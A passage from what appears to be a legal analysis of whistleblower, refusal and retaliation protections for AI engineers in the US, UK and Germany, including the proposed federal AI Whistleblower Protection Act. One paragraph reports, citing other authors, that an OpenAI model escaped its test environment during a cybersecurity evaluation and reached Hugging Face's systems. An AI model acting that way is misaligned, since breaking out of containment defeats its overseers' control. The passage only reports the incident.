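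That wording fits variant C better than the wording of any of the American laws. The engineer doesn't have to show that foreigners are part of "the public", or that the danger is substantial and specific. One person whom the agency might wrongly detain or attack could be enough. A report to the employer qualifies for protection most easily. Wider disclosures, including some to the press, have to meet stricter conditions.

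The disclosure must also contain information, not just an accusation. This could matter for the DeepMind engineer who left flyers accusing Google of supplying forces that commit genocide. A tribunal would probably ask what facts he conveyed, to whom, and why he believed them.

Workers lose much of this protection when the information is secret. A disclosure doesn't qualify for protection if the worker commits a crime by making it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures of certain defence or intelligence information without authority. Current and former members of the intelligence services can commit an offence even if the disclosure isn't damaging. The whistleblower rules don't cover employment for the purposes of MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a company could argue that this exclusion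 applies to an engineer who works full-time on one of these agencies' contracts.

As in the United States, good motives are not a defence. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to a newspaper and argued that he had acted in the public interest. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the 1989 act allowed no such defence. It considered this compatible with free speech because he could have taken his concerns to authorized officials, or asked permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended that Parliament create a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive such concerns. Parliament replaced older espionage laws in 2023 but left the 1989 act in force.

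## Refusing to do the work

After sending a careful report to the compliance office, the engineer in the filter example must still either loosen the filter by Friday, as instructed, or refuse. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for refusing a task. The main exceptions are when the task is illegal, when it violates a clear public policy, when the worker's religion forbids it, or when workers act together over their working conditions.

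### Refusing to break the law

California's general whistleblower law sets a harder test for refusals than for reports. Under section 1102.5, as published on FindLaw, an employee who reports needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, but one who refuses must have declined to take part in "an activity that would result in a violation". In 2019 a California appeal court held in Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would have broken a law. An employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that an activity is illegal can therefore be protected for reporting it but not for refusing to take part.

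Treating reports and refusals differently makes some sense, because a report may lead only to an inquiry, while a refusal can stop the work. But the rule puts the risk on the engineer, who knows least and, unlike the company's lawyers, usually can't ask the agency which law authorizes its profiling. An engineer who has doubts can ask management in writing for the legal basis before refusing. If the request explains why the work looks illegal, it may also count as a protected report.

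Workers have done better when the illegality was plain. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield*, an employee alleged that the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to fix retail prices. California's Supreme Court let him sue for damages in 1980, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). The California court relied on a 1959 case in which a man lost his job for refusing to give false answers to a legislative committee. Neither man needed secret information to know that the act was illegal. An employee who wins under section 1102.5 may also get the job back, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from CSUSB, a California state university.

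New York protects refusal more broadly. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees who report danger. It also protects those who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if that belief is mistaken.

### A clear mandate of public policy

In many states, judges also let workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. The Pierce case is the best guide to whether a professional code of ethics can support such a claim.

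Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for use in the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula.

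Pierce told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. She resigned the following month, believing that Ortho was about to demote her. The judges assumed, in her favour, that Ortho had dismissed her over the dispute.

The majority recognized a new right to sue but ruled that Pierce could not use it. Under the new rule, an employer may not dismiss a worker for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations or earlier court decisions. A professional code may express one "in certain instances", but probably not if it serves only the profession's own interests. The worker has to identify a specific rule and cannot rely on personal morals alone.

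Pierce had relied on the Hippocratic oath's promise never to do harm. The majority considered this too general to forbid research that involved no human testing, which could not begin without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She had also called saccharin controversial, not dangerous. Justice Pollock, who wrote the opinion, predicted "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. But he said the case would be "far different" if the FDA had rejected the formula and Ortho had insisted on testing it anyway.

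Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce deserved a trial. He quoted several detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki, any of which might have supported her. The majority noted that she had not relied on them. Engineers who refuse a task should therefore say at the time which rule it would break.

The computing codes would probably not be enough. The ACM's duty to avoid harm is about as general as the oath. The ACM gives more specific advice on merging data collections, but it calls for special care rather than forbidding the work. Pashman also emphasized the codes of licensed professions, and software engineers generally don't need a licence. But the engineer in the filter example is better placed than Pierce in one respect. No regulator has to approve the new cut-off before the agency starts using it, so harm could follow almost immediately.

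The public policy rule varies by state, and by 1980, courts in several states, including Alabama and Florida, had declined to adopt it. New Jersey's legislature went further than Pierce in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, which protects workers who refuse to take part in anything they reasonably believe is illegal or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare.

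### Religious conscience

Religious objectors have rights that most other objectors lack, and one of the leading cases involved weapons. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. When the foundry closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. He looked for another job at the company, found that every remaining department made weapons, and asked to be laid off. The company refused, so he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

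In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court held in Thomas v. Review Board that Indiana had violated Thomas's right to practise his religion. A state may not heavily pressure people to abandon their religious beliefs by withholding an important benefit, unless it has no milder way to achieve a compelling aim. Indiana feared that too many people would quit for personal reasons and that employers would start questioning applicants about their faith, but it had no evidence of either.

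Thomas had trouble explaining his belief, and a fellow Witness at the factory saw nothing wrong with the work. He also said he would willingly make raw steel that might end up in a tank. Indiana's highest court found this inconsistent, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should not decide whether a believer has drawn a sensible line. Some AI engineers draw a similar line when they agree to improve a general model but not to adapt it for an army.

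The ruling protects only beliefs rooted in religion, so Thomas would have lost if his objection had been what Indiana's court called a "personal philosophical choice". It also bound the state rather than his employer, so he won benefits but did not get his old job back.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". For decades, lower courts had often excused employers who faced more than a trivial cost. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who worked for the Postal Service, refused Sunday shifts, was disciplined and resigned. Howe (2023), in *Justices rule in favor of evangelical Christian postal worker*, reports that all nine justices rejected the lower courts' approach. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer must show that the accommodation would bring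 "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". The American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ruling Groff v. DeJoy* notes that the justices did not decide whether the Postal Service should have accommodated Groff.

A large AI company would struggle to meet that test if an engineer refused to relax one filter, because a colleague could make the change in minutes. A small contractor with only one engineer cleared for the work might meet it. A company whose staff all work on military systems might also have no other work to offer the engineer.

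The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, counts moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as traditional religious views. A lifelong pacifist who belongs to no church may therefore qualify for protection, but an engineer who objects to one war, one president or one unreliable model probably won't.

### Refusing together

Employees who act together may have legal protection that they would lack if they acted alone. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act jointly for "mutual aid or protection". It does not protect supervisors, which could exclude engineers who lead teams. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had violated the act by firing seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore.

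A cold workshop is plainly a working condition, but it is an open question whether a customer's conduct can be one. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court let workers distribute leaflets about the minimum wage and a state labour law, though neither was in dispute with their employer. The Court also warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees. A petition against the bombing of another country seems close to that limit.

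Engineers can strengthen their case by tying the protest to their own jobs. They might demand to know what their work is for, or ask the company not to punish anyone who declines military tasks. They might also cite a fear of legal liability for helping a client break the law. Management would probably answer that choosing customers is its decision. That answer is fairly strong against a demand to cancel a contract but weaker against one for a right to opt out, because employees' daily tasks are hard to separate from their working conditions.

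American labour law generally doesn't protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work and draw pay but refuse some tasks. Ten engineers who refuse to work on one filter but do everything else could therefore be worse off than ten who walk out. Google's cloud engineers kept their jobs after refusing to build the air gap in 2018, but this law may not have required Google to keep them. Walking out is also risky, because an employer can permanently replace people who strike over such demands.

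Anyone challenging Google's dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins would have to address both the protesters' objection to a contract with Israel and their choice to protest inside Google's offices. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that workers who had seized a factory could not claim the protection of the National Labor Relations Act. Google could cite that ruling, and the protesters could reply that a peaceful sit-in of a few hours is very different from seizing a factory.

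### Conscience in German law

German law protects secular conscience as well as religion, including in private companies. An employer may decide the details of an employee's work but must fairly weigh both sides' interests in doing so. If a task would cause a serious conflict of conscience and the employee has said so, the employer must take that into account.

Part of the test comes from a Federal Labour Court judgment of 24 May 1989 on conscience and dismissal, which Kort (1990) discusses in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*. The employee's freedom of conscience and the employer's freedom to run a business are both constitutional rights, so judges try to preserve as much of each as they can. They consider how serious the intrusion is, how likely it is to happen again, and that both sides accepted some limits by signing the contract.

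The same court applied these principles to a Muslim shop worker who refused to work in the drinks section of a department store. The headnote of the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011) states that an employer who insists on the work despite a serious conflict of faith may be misusing its discretion. The court overturned a ruling that had upheld the worker's dismissal, but as the law firm GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* explains, refusing a task that the contract covers can still justify dismissal. The outcome depends largely on whether the employer has other suitable work.

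A 2026 case from Munich shows how a sincere objector can lose. In August 2024 the city's transport company covered one tram in army camouflage with a recruiting slogan, "Mach was wirklich zählt" ("Do what really matters"). A driver whom the state had recognized as a conscientious objector in 1993 went to management with two colleagues and said he could not drive it. Management refused to make an exception. When the company assigned him the tram in May 2025, he radioed the dispatcher, who arranged a swap at the end of the line. The company sent him a formal reprimand.

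ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026) accepted that his conflict was real, partly because he had raised it with management months before the incident. Once an employee has shown a genuine conflict, German judges do not ask whether the belief is reasonable. But the Munich court still ruled, on 20 May 2026, that he had to drive the tram, for three reasons:

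- Driving a tram that carries army advertising is far from the core of an objection to war, which is having to shoot people.
- The driver had been given this tram once in 21 months. The judgment says that regular assignments would have to be treated differently.
- Planning around one driver would be easy, but the company would then owe the same treatment to all of its roughly 5,000 employees, some of whom might object to other advertisements or to repairing the vehicles.

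The driver has appealed. The third reason is the least convincing, because only three of about 650 tram drivers had objected to this tram. If a company can always point to others who might object, a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience won't help many people.

In April 2003, a 48-year-old German military officer refused to keep developing a software program because of the Iraq war. According to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005), he persuaded the Federal Administrative Court that his moral decision was serious, and it held that an order could not override his freedom of conscience and was "invalid for the soldier". He was resisting the state directly, so the ruling doesn't settle what a private company owes its staff, but it suggests that German judges take an objection to writing code as seriously as an objection to carrying a weapon.

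### Refusal, reassignment and resignation

Workers in these cases have three different ways to get out of the work. One is a right to refuse, which lets an employee decline a task and keep the same job. California gives employees this right when the task would break the law.

A right to be reassigned is weaker than a right to refuse the work, because it depends on the employer having other work. In practice, Title VII and German law often provide only a right to reassignment. Reassignment can also damage a career. Ortho offered Pierce other projects at the same salary, but she said her supervisor also told her that senior managers considered her unfit for promotion.

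Under Thomas, a worker who quits over a religious objection can claim unemployment pay, but the employer does not have to change anything. For a well-paid AI engineer, that pay would replace only a small part of a salary and none of the company shares that often come with it. A secular objector can't rely on Thomas to claim unemployment pay, and would need to show that the state's own rules treat the objection as a good reason for quitting.

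An engineer who says only "I won't do this" may leave it unclear whether they want to leave the project or the employer. Asking for a transfer is often safer because it gives the employer an easy solution and creates a record that the engineer was willing to keep working.

### Refusing to raise the cut-off

In variant A, the engineer in California has a right to refuse if the profiling really is illegal. The company might argue that the engineer only changed a number and that the agency did the profiling. But section 1102.5 refers to an activity that "would result in" a violation, which seems broad enough to include knowingly helping a client break the law. Proof is a bigger problem, because if a judge had secretly approved the interceptions, the refusal would lose its protection, while a report based on the same evidence would keep it. The engineer should therefore report first, and refuse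 only if the evidence is strong.

The engineer has very little protection in Variant B, because a company's usage policy is not a law and breaking it doesn't violate public policy in the sense used in Pierce. The New Jersey judges cited a discouraging case in which General Motors fired an employee who had urged management to correct misleading statements to the public. A federal court in Missouri found no clear mandate of public policy and ruled for the company.

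If the false policy statement illegally deceives customers or investors, the violation is the statement rather than the filter, so the engineer would have a better legal reason to refuse to write or approve the statement than to refuse to change the cut-off.

In variant C, the profiling is lawful, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect a refusal. A claim based on public policy would closely resemble Pierce's, although test results showing that the model merges people's records are better evidence than a scientific controversy. An engineer in New York could argue that the work poses a substantial and specific danger, but would face the same dispute over whether foreigners abroad count as "the public".

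Title VII would not help an engineer who fears that the model will confuse two people, because that fear is a technical judgement and not a religious one. A pacifist colleague who had never tested the model could have a stronger right to avoid the task than the engineer who found the fault.

In Germany, the engineer could argue that helping to choose whom an agency detains or attacks is much more a matter of conscience than driving a painted tram. The company could also easily assign a single filter change to someone else. But the engineer would have to show a serious moral conflict, not just doubts about accuracy, and that would be harder for someone who knowingly joined a team serving intelligence agencies.

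## Retaliation, silence agreements and the proposed federal law

An engineer who is fired after making a report usually has to prove that the report contributed to the firing. Companies rarely admit this and tend to cite poor performance, a reorganization or a breach of confidentiality instead. They also hold most of the documents that could show otherwise.

### How an employee proves retaliation

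Sarbanes-Oxley, California's section 1102.5 and the federal law for defence contractors all divide the proof into two stages. The employee goes first and has to show four things:

- the employee made a report that the law protects
- the employer knew about the report or suspected it
- the employer then did something harmful, such as dismissing or demoting the employee
- the report was a "contributing factor" in that decision

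The employee only has to show that each of these is more likely true than not. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

An engineer who claims retaliation has to prove that the employer knew who made the report, which complicates the choice between reporting anonymously and signing. An anonymous letter to a regulator makes retaliation less likely, but if the company guesses who wrote it and fires the engineer, the engineer has to prove that the company guessed. A signed report to the compliance office exposes the engineer more but leaves a dated record that the company knew.

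In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee who sues for retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley must show that whistleblowing contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer felt any hostility. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's customers, and securities rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that UBS traders were pressing him to slant his research in favour of their business. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and blamed cost-cutting. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of "retaliatory intent", the requirement that the Supreme Court then rejected.

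This could matter a lot in government work, where a manager may have nothing against the engineer and only want to keep the client happy. Suppose the manager in the filter example moves the engineer to a worse job because the agency is uneasy about having a critic on its account, and even thinks the engineer will be happier there. Under the reasoning in Murray, the manager's good intentions are no defence if the report contributed to the move.

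A claim can also take many years. In 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that a report must actually have contributed to the decision.

Employees often rely on timing to show that an employer retaliated because of a report. California presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her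 objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch say almost no one could prove this was retaliation. If California law covers her, though, the timing would help her. She might find it harder to show that her objections were protected, since a product can raise safety concerns without breaking any law.

A company has a stronger defence if a government client withdraws the engineer's security clearance, because it can say it would have had to take the engineer off classified work in any case. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Department of the Navy v. Egan, courts have been very reluctant to review an agency's reasons for denying a clearance. The engineer's best reply would be that the company had unclassified work available and chose dismissal instead.

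### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. His suit concerns xAI's general approach to safety and involves no government client. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his allegations. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, and no court had yet ruled on the claims.

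Kim joined xAI in 2024 and says he was promoted to a leading position within months. By his account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's directions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

If these allegations are true, Kim should have little trouble proving three of the four elements. Ba knew about the complaints because Kim made them to him, dismissal is clearly a harm, and the timing suggests a link. The presentation may also have given Ba a motive, because Kim would have been telling Ba's colleagues about problems that Ba had allegedly refused to fix.

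Kim may find it harder to show that the law protected his complaints. According to the suit, he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Section 1102.5 protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes is a violation, and xAI could argue that Kim was only predicting violations. Kim could cite the Killgore case, in which Killgore objected before anyone had signed the Army's environmental assessment. But Killgore could name the law and the document, so it will matter how specific Kim's complaints to Ba were.

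SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger would have fit Kim's complaints better, but it took effect more than three months after his dismissal. If he proves his part of the case under section 1102.5, xAI must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

### Remedies and success rates

An employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can get the job back, with lost pay, interest, and compensation that includes legal costs, but not punitive damages. California's section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which an employee punished for reporting a breach of SB 53 could claim. SB 53 also lets covered employees seek a temporary court order while the case continues and recover legal fees if they win.

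The $10,000 penalty will not deter a large AI company. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median total pay at about $557,000 a year. The penalty is less than a week of that pay. Executives probably worry more about a lawsuit's publicity and the disclosure of internal emails.

Getting the job back may also be worth less than it sounds. An engineer who returns to a small team after two years of litigation will probably find that the project has moved on and the manager still influences pay and promotion. If the work was classified, the client may not want the engineer back.

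The available figures on how often whistleblowers win are discouraging but fairly old. Gitau and colleagues cite Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases. Many of those employees lost because they worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies, a gap that Congress closed in 2010. The early record for contractors' staff, under the 2013 pilot law, was no better. Neither set of figures shows how many employees settled, and a settlement is often the most that either side wants.

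### Silence agreements, arbitration and equity

Some employees never report concerns because they believe they have signed away the right to do so. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but badly drafted agreements can seem to forbid reporting to a regulator.

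In May 2024, OpenAI was criticized for pressing departing staff to sign both kinds of promise or lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and her co-authors. Under pressure from the press, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, but the promise did not prevent other companies from writing similar agreements.

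A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

An agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the GAO found in March 2026 that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting because they don't know the terms are unenforceable. An employee would need a lawyer to find out, and many would rather keep quiet than hire one.

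The SEC addresses this problem through Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of an agreement alone, without showing that the agreement silenced anyone. It brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty for a JPMorgan business that had asked customers, not staff, to sign confidentiality terms.

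The rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would help an engineer whose company had lied to investors about military work, but not one who wanted to tell a member of Congress that a filter was dangerous. SB 53 goes further but covers fewer people. It forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

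Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. Arbitration can be quicker, but the hearings are normally private, so colleagues may never learn that someone complained. Sarbanes-Oxley voids such clauses for claims brought under it. California can't easily do the same, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements. An engineer with a good claim under section 1102.5 may therefore have to argue it in a private hearing.

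Equity gives an unlisted company further power over its staff. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees often depend on sales organized by the company, which can decide who takes part. A dismissed engineer may own shares worth several years' salary and have no way to sell them. Once a company lists its shares, former employees can usually sell the ones they own, though they may still lose any that have not vested.

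Gitau and colleagues point out that many foreign engineers in the United States work on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing a job could also force them and their families to leave the country.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill for AI workers in May 2025, with Chris Coons, a Democrat, among its first co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays for work, so it would apply to more than the companies that develop AI. A defence contractor that builds a product around Claude would have to comply, and so would a bank that uses ChatGPT.

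The bill protects reports about three kinds of problem:

- any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these groups. They can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they can report it to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate the problem or act on it. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation, but it doesn't protect reports to journalists.

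An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

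Under the bill, employees must file a complaint with the Labor Department before they can sue. The bill applies the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law to that complaint, and that law gives employees 90 days to file. The National Whistleblower Center tells supporters in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that employees would have at least three years to file a claim, which is roughly right for the lawsuit but not for the complaint. Unless Congress changes the wording, an engineer who waited a year before complaining might lose the right to sue as well.

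### Arguments over the bill

Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would place very little burden on companies. It requires no tests, licences or paperwork, and a company can comply by not punishing people who lawfully report problems. The government would learn about dangers from the people most likely to notice them. Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in June 2025, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its sponsors presented it as a response to restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements, which they said discourage reports to Congress and federal agencies (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)).

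Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, which they offer as evidence that insiders are useful. But the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and the AI bill offers no such reward. The SEC's results show that people report when the law both protects and pays them, so the results are weaker evidence for a bill that offers only protection.

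The strongest argument for the bill is that it covers dangers that break no law. Sayidali and her co-authors describe an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. California's general law would have protected the employee only if they suspected a violation, and SB 53 only if there was a risk of catastrophe.

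Opponents could repeat the business groups' complaint about SB 53, that a test based on danger is too subjective. A disgruntled employee might also use a safety complaint as cover for taking trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold think the bill deals with this adequately, because it protects only lawful reports about specific dangers, made to officials or to people inside the company. They expect that it would not protect warnings about highly speculative harms. As of June 2025, they had seen no substantial resistance from industry, but companies have little reason to fight the bill while it isn't advancing.

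Much of the detailed criticism comes from people who want Congress to pass the bill. Gitau and colleagues object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. In their view, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could cite any cosmetic step as its response. They overstate the burden a little, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But a company's lawyers would argue about what "appropriately" means, and the bill would work better without those words.

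They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators who test a company's models. The bill currently gives evaluators no claim against a developer that cuts off their access after a critical finding. They would add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, criminal penalties for managers, protection for visa holders, and a rule, like the SEC's, against agreements that discourage reports. The rule on agreements would help employees more than most of the other changes, because it would reach people who have not yet decided whether to speak.

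The bill doesn't say whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues argue that leaving this to the courts could deprive employees of most of what they lost. If courts exclude equity, the bill's doubling of back pay still makes up for much of the gap in a typical engineer's annual pay. If equity accounts for 44 to 57% of a $557,000 package, as in the Anthropic figures, twice the cash portion is about $480,000 to $620,000, which is close to the whole package. The doubling does much less to replace shares built up over several years. It also helps less if the engineer quickly finds another job, because courts usually subtract new earnings from back pay.

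Gitau and colleagues also ask for court orders that would keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case. This may be partly unnecessary, because the aviation law's procedures already require the Labor Department to order temporary reinstatement when it finds reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so Congress would do well to state clearly that they can.

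### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions in 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and her co-authors wrote that the amendment improved on Grassley's bill by covering contractors as well as employees. But the bill already covers independent contractors, so the difference may be small.

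The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the text that the two chambers negotiated. Its titles on procurement and research contain no protection for AI whistleblowers, although the research title includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. The negotiators could have put the amendment elsewhere in the bill rather than dropping it, since the bill has nine divisions, including one called "Other Matters".

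The way Congress assembled the text gives some reason to doubt that it includes the amendment. The Senate Armed Services Committee said the text was based on its own version from 16 June and the version the House passed in July, and did not mention a bill passed by the full Senate. If the amendment was waiting for a vote in the full Senate, the negotiators would have had to add it themselves. Until Congress enacts such a provision, AI engineers have only the existing laws to protect them.

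A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and her co-authors consider them less complete than those in Grassley's bill. It appears to be the draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill.

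The Roll Call article describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override included SB 53, a safety researcher in California would lose the right to report a breach of that act, and would be worse off unless the new federal protection was at least as good. General employment laws such as New York's section 740 would be more likely to survive, because they don't regulate AI. A coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress in December 2025 to support Grassley's bill but oppose federal preemption.

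### Reports about lawful government uses

Grassley's bill would protect some reports about lawful government uses of AI. It covers dangers from the "use" of AI as well as its development, and does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for lawful federal activity. It also does not exclude intelligence contractors, who now have to rely on a process that the President controls. The bill would let them take a case to a jury.

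In variant C of the filter example, the engineer could report the merged records as a danger to public safety. If the company answered that foreigners abroad are not "the public", the engineer could instead cite the bill's reference to national security, because an agency that confuses two people may detain the wrong one and miss the person it was looking for.

The bill's wording on failure to respond would cause more difficulty, because it doesn't say whether the failure has to be the company's or can be the client's. If the company gave its test results to the agency and the agency accepted the risk, the company could argue that it had responded appropriately. If an engineer is the first to notice the fault, nobody has yet had a chance to respond. It would help to send the manager a written description of the errors before the change goes ahead. If the manager still insists on raising the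 cut-off, the engineer can report that as a failure to respond.

In variant B, Grassley's bill would protect an engineer who complained directly to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's false policy deceives customers, because the commission is a regulator. The law for intelligence contractors doesn't protect complaints made directly to the commission. If the policy is merely out of date and deceives nobody, the bill would not protect the engineer.

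The bill would also protect an engineer who is told to install a frontier model on a client's network and reports that thieves could easily copy the model. The report would not have to show a danger to the public or a breach of law. This could be one of the more useful provisions for staff who deliver models to government sites.

Secrecy limits all of these protections. The bill covers only a "lawful act" of reporting and creates no procedure for classified information. In variant A, the engineer could tell any member of Congress that the agency was breaking the law, but sending classified intercepts to an office without cleared staff would probably be a crime and so fall outside the bill. Even a lawful report could lead to a difficult trial, because the government can ask a court to exclude state secrets from evidence, which sometimes ends the case.

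Protection also depends on who receives the report. An engineer who works beside the agency's analysts might tell one of them about a fault, but the bill lists regulators and law enforcement agencies, not clients. The agency's inspector general might count as law enforcement, though the bill doesn't say so. A report to the engineer's own supervisor would be safer.

The bill would not protect an engineer who simply declined to raise the cut-off. Gitau and colleagues would add protection for employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. That would improve on California's stricter test for refusals in variant A, but in variants B and C the company could still fire the engineer for refusing.

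## Internal channels for concerns about military and government work

A company can protect its staff more than the law does, for example by promising not to punish an engineer who questions a lawful contract or stays off the project. This requires an internal channel, a procedure through which staff can raise a concern and have someone examine it. Many companies have one for fraud and harassment. Disputes over government work are harder to handle because the facts may be secret and senior managers have usually already approved the contract.

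### SB 53 and the White House accord

SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run a channel for reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of the act. Under the text on FindLaw, covered employees must be able to report anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

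The channel only has to accept a narrow range of concerns. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a company could comply fully and still give its staff nowhere to question a lawful profiling contract. LawAI also points out that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest hunch could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished them.

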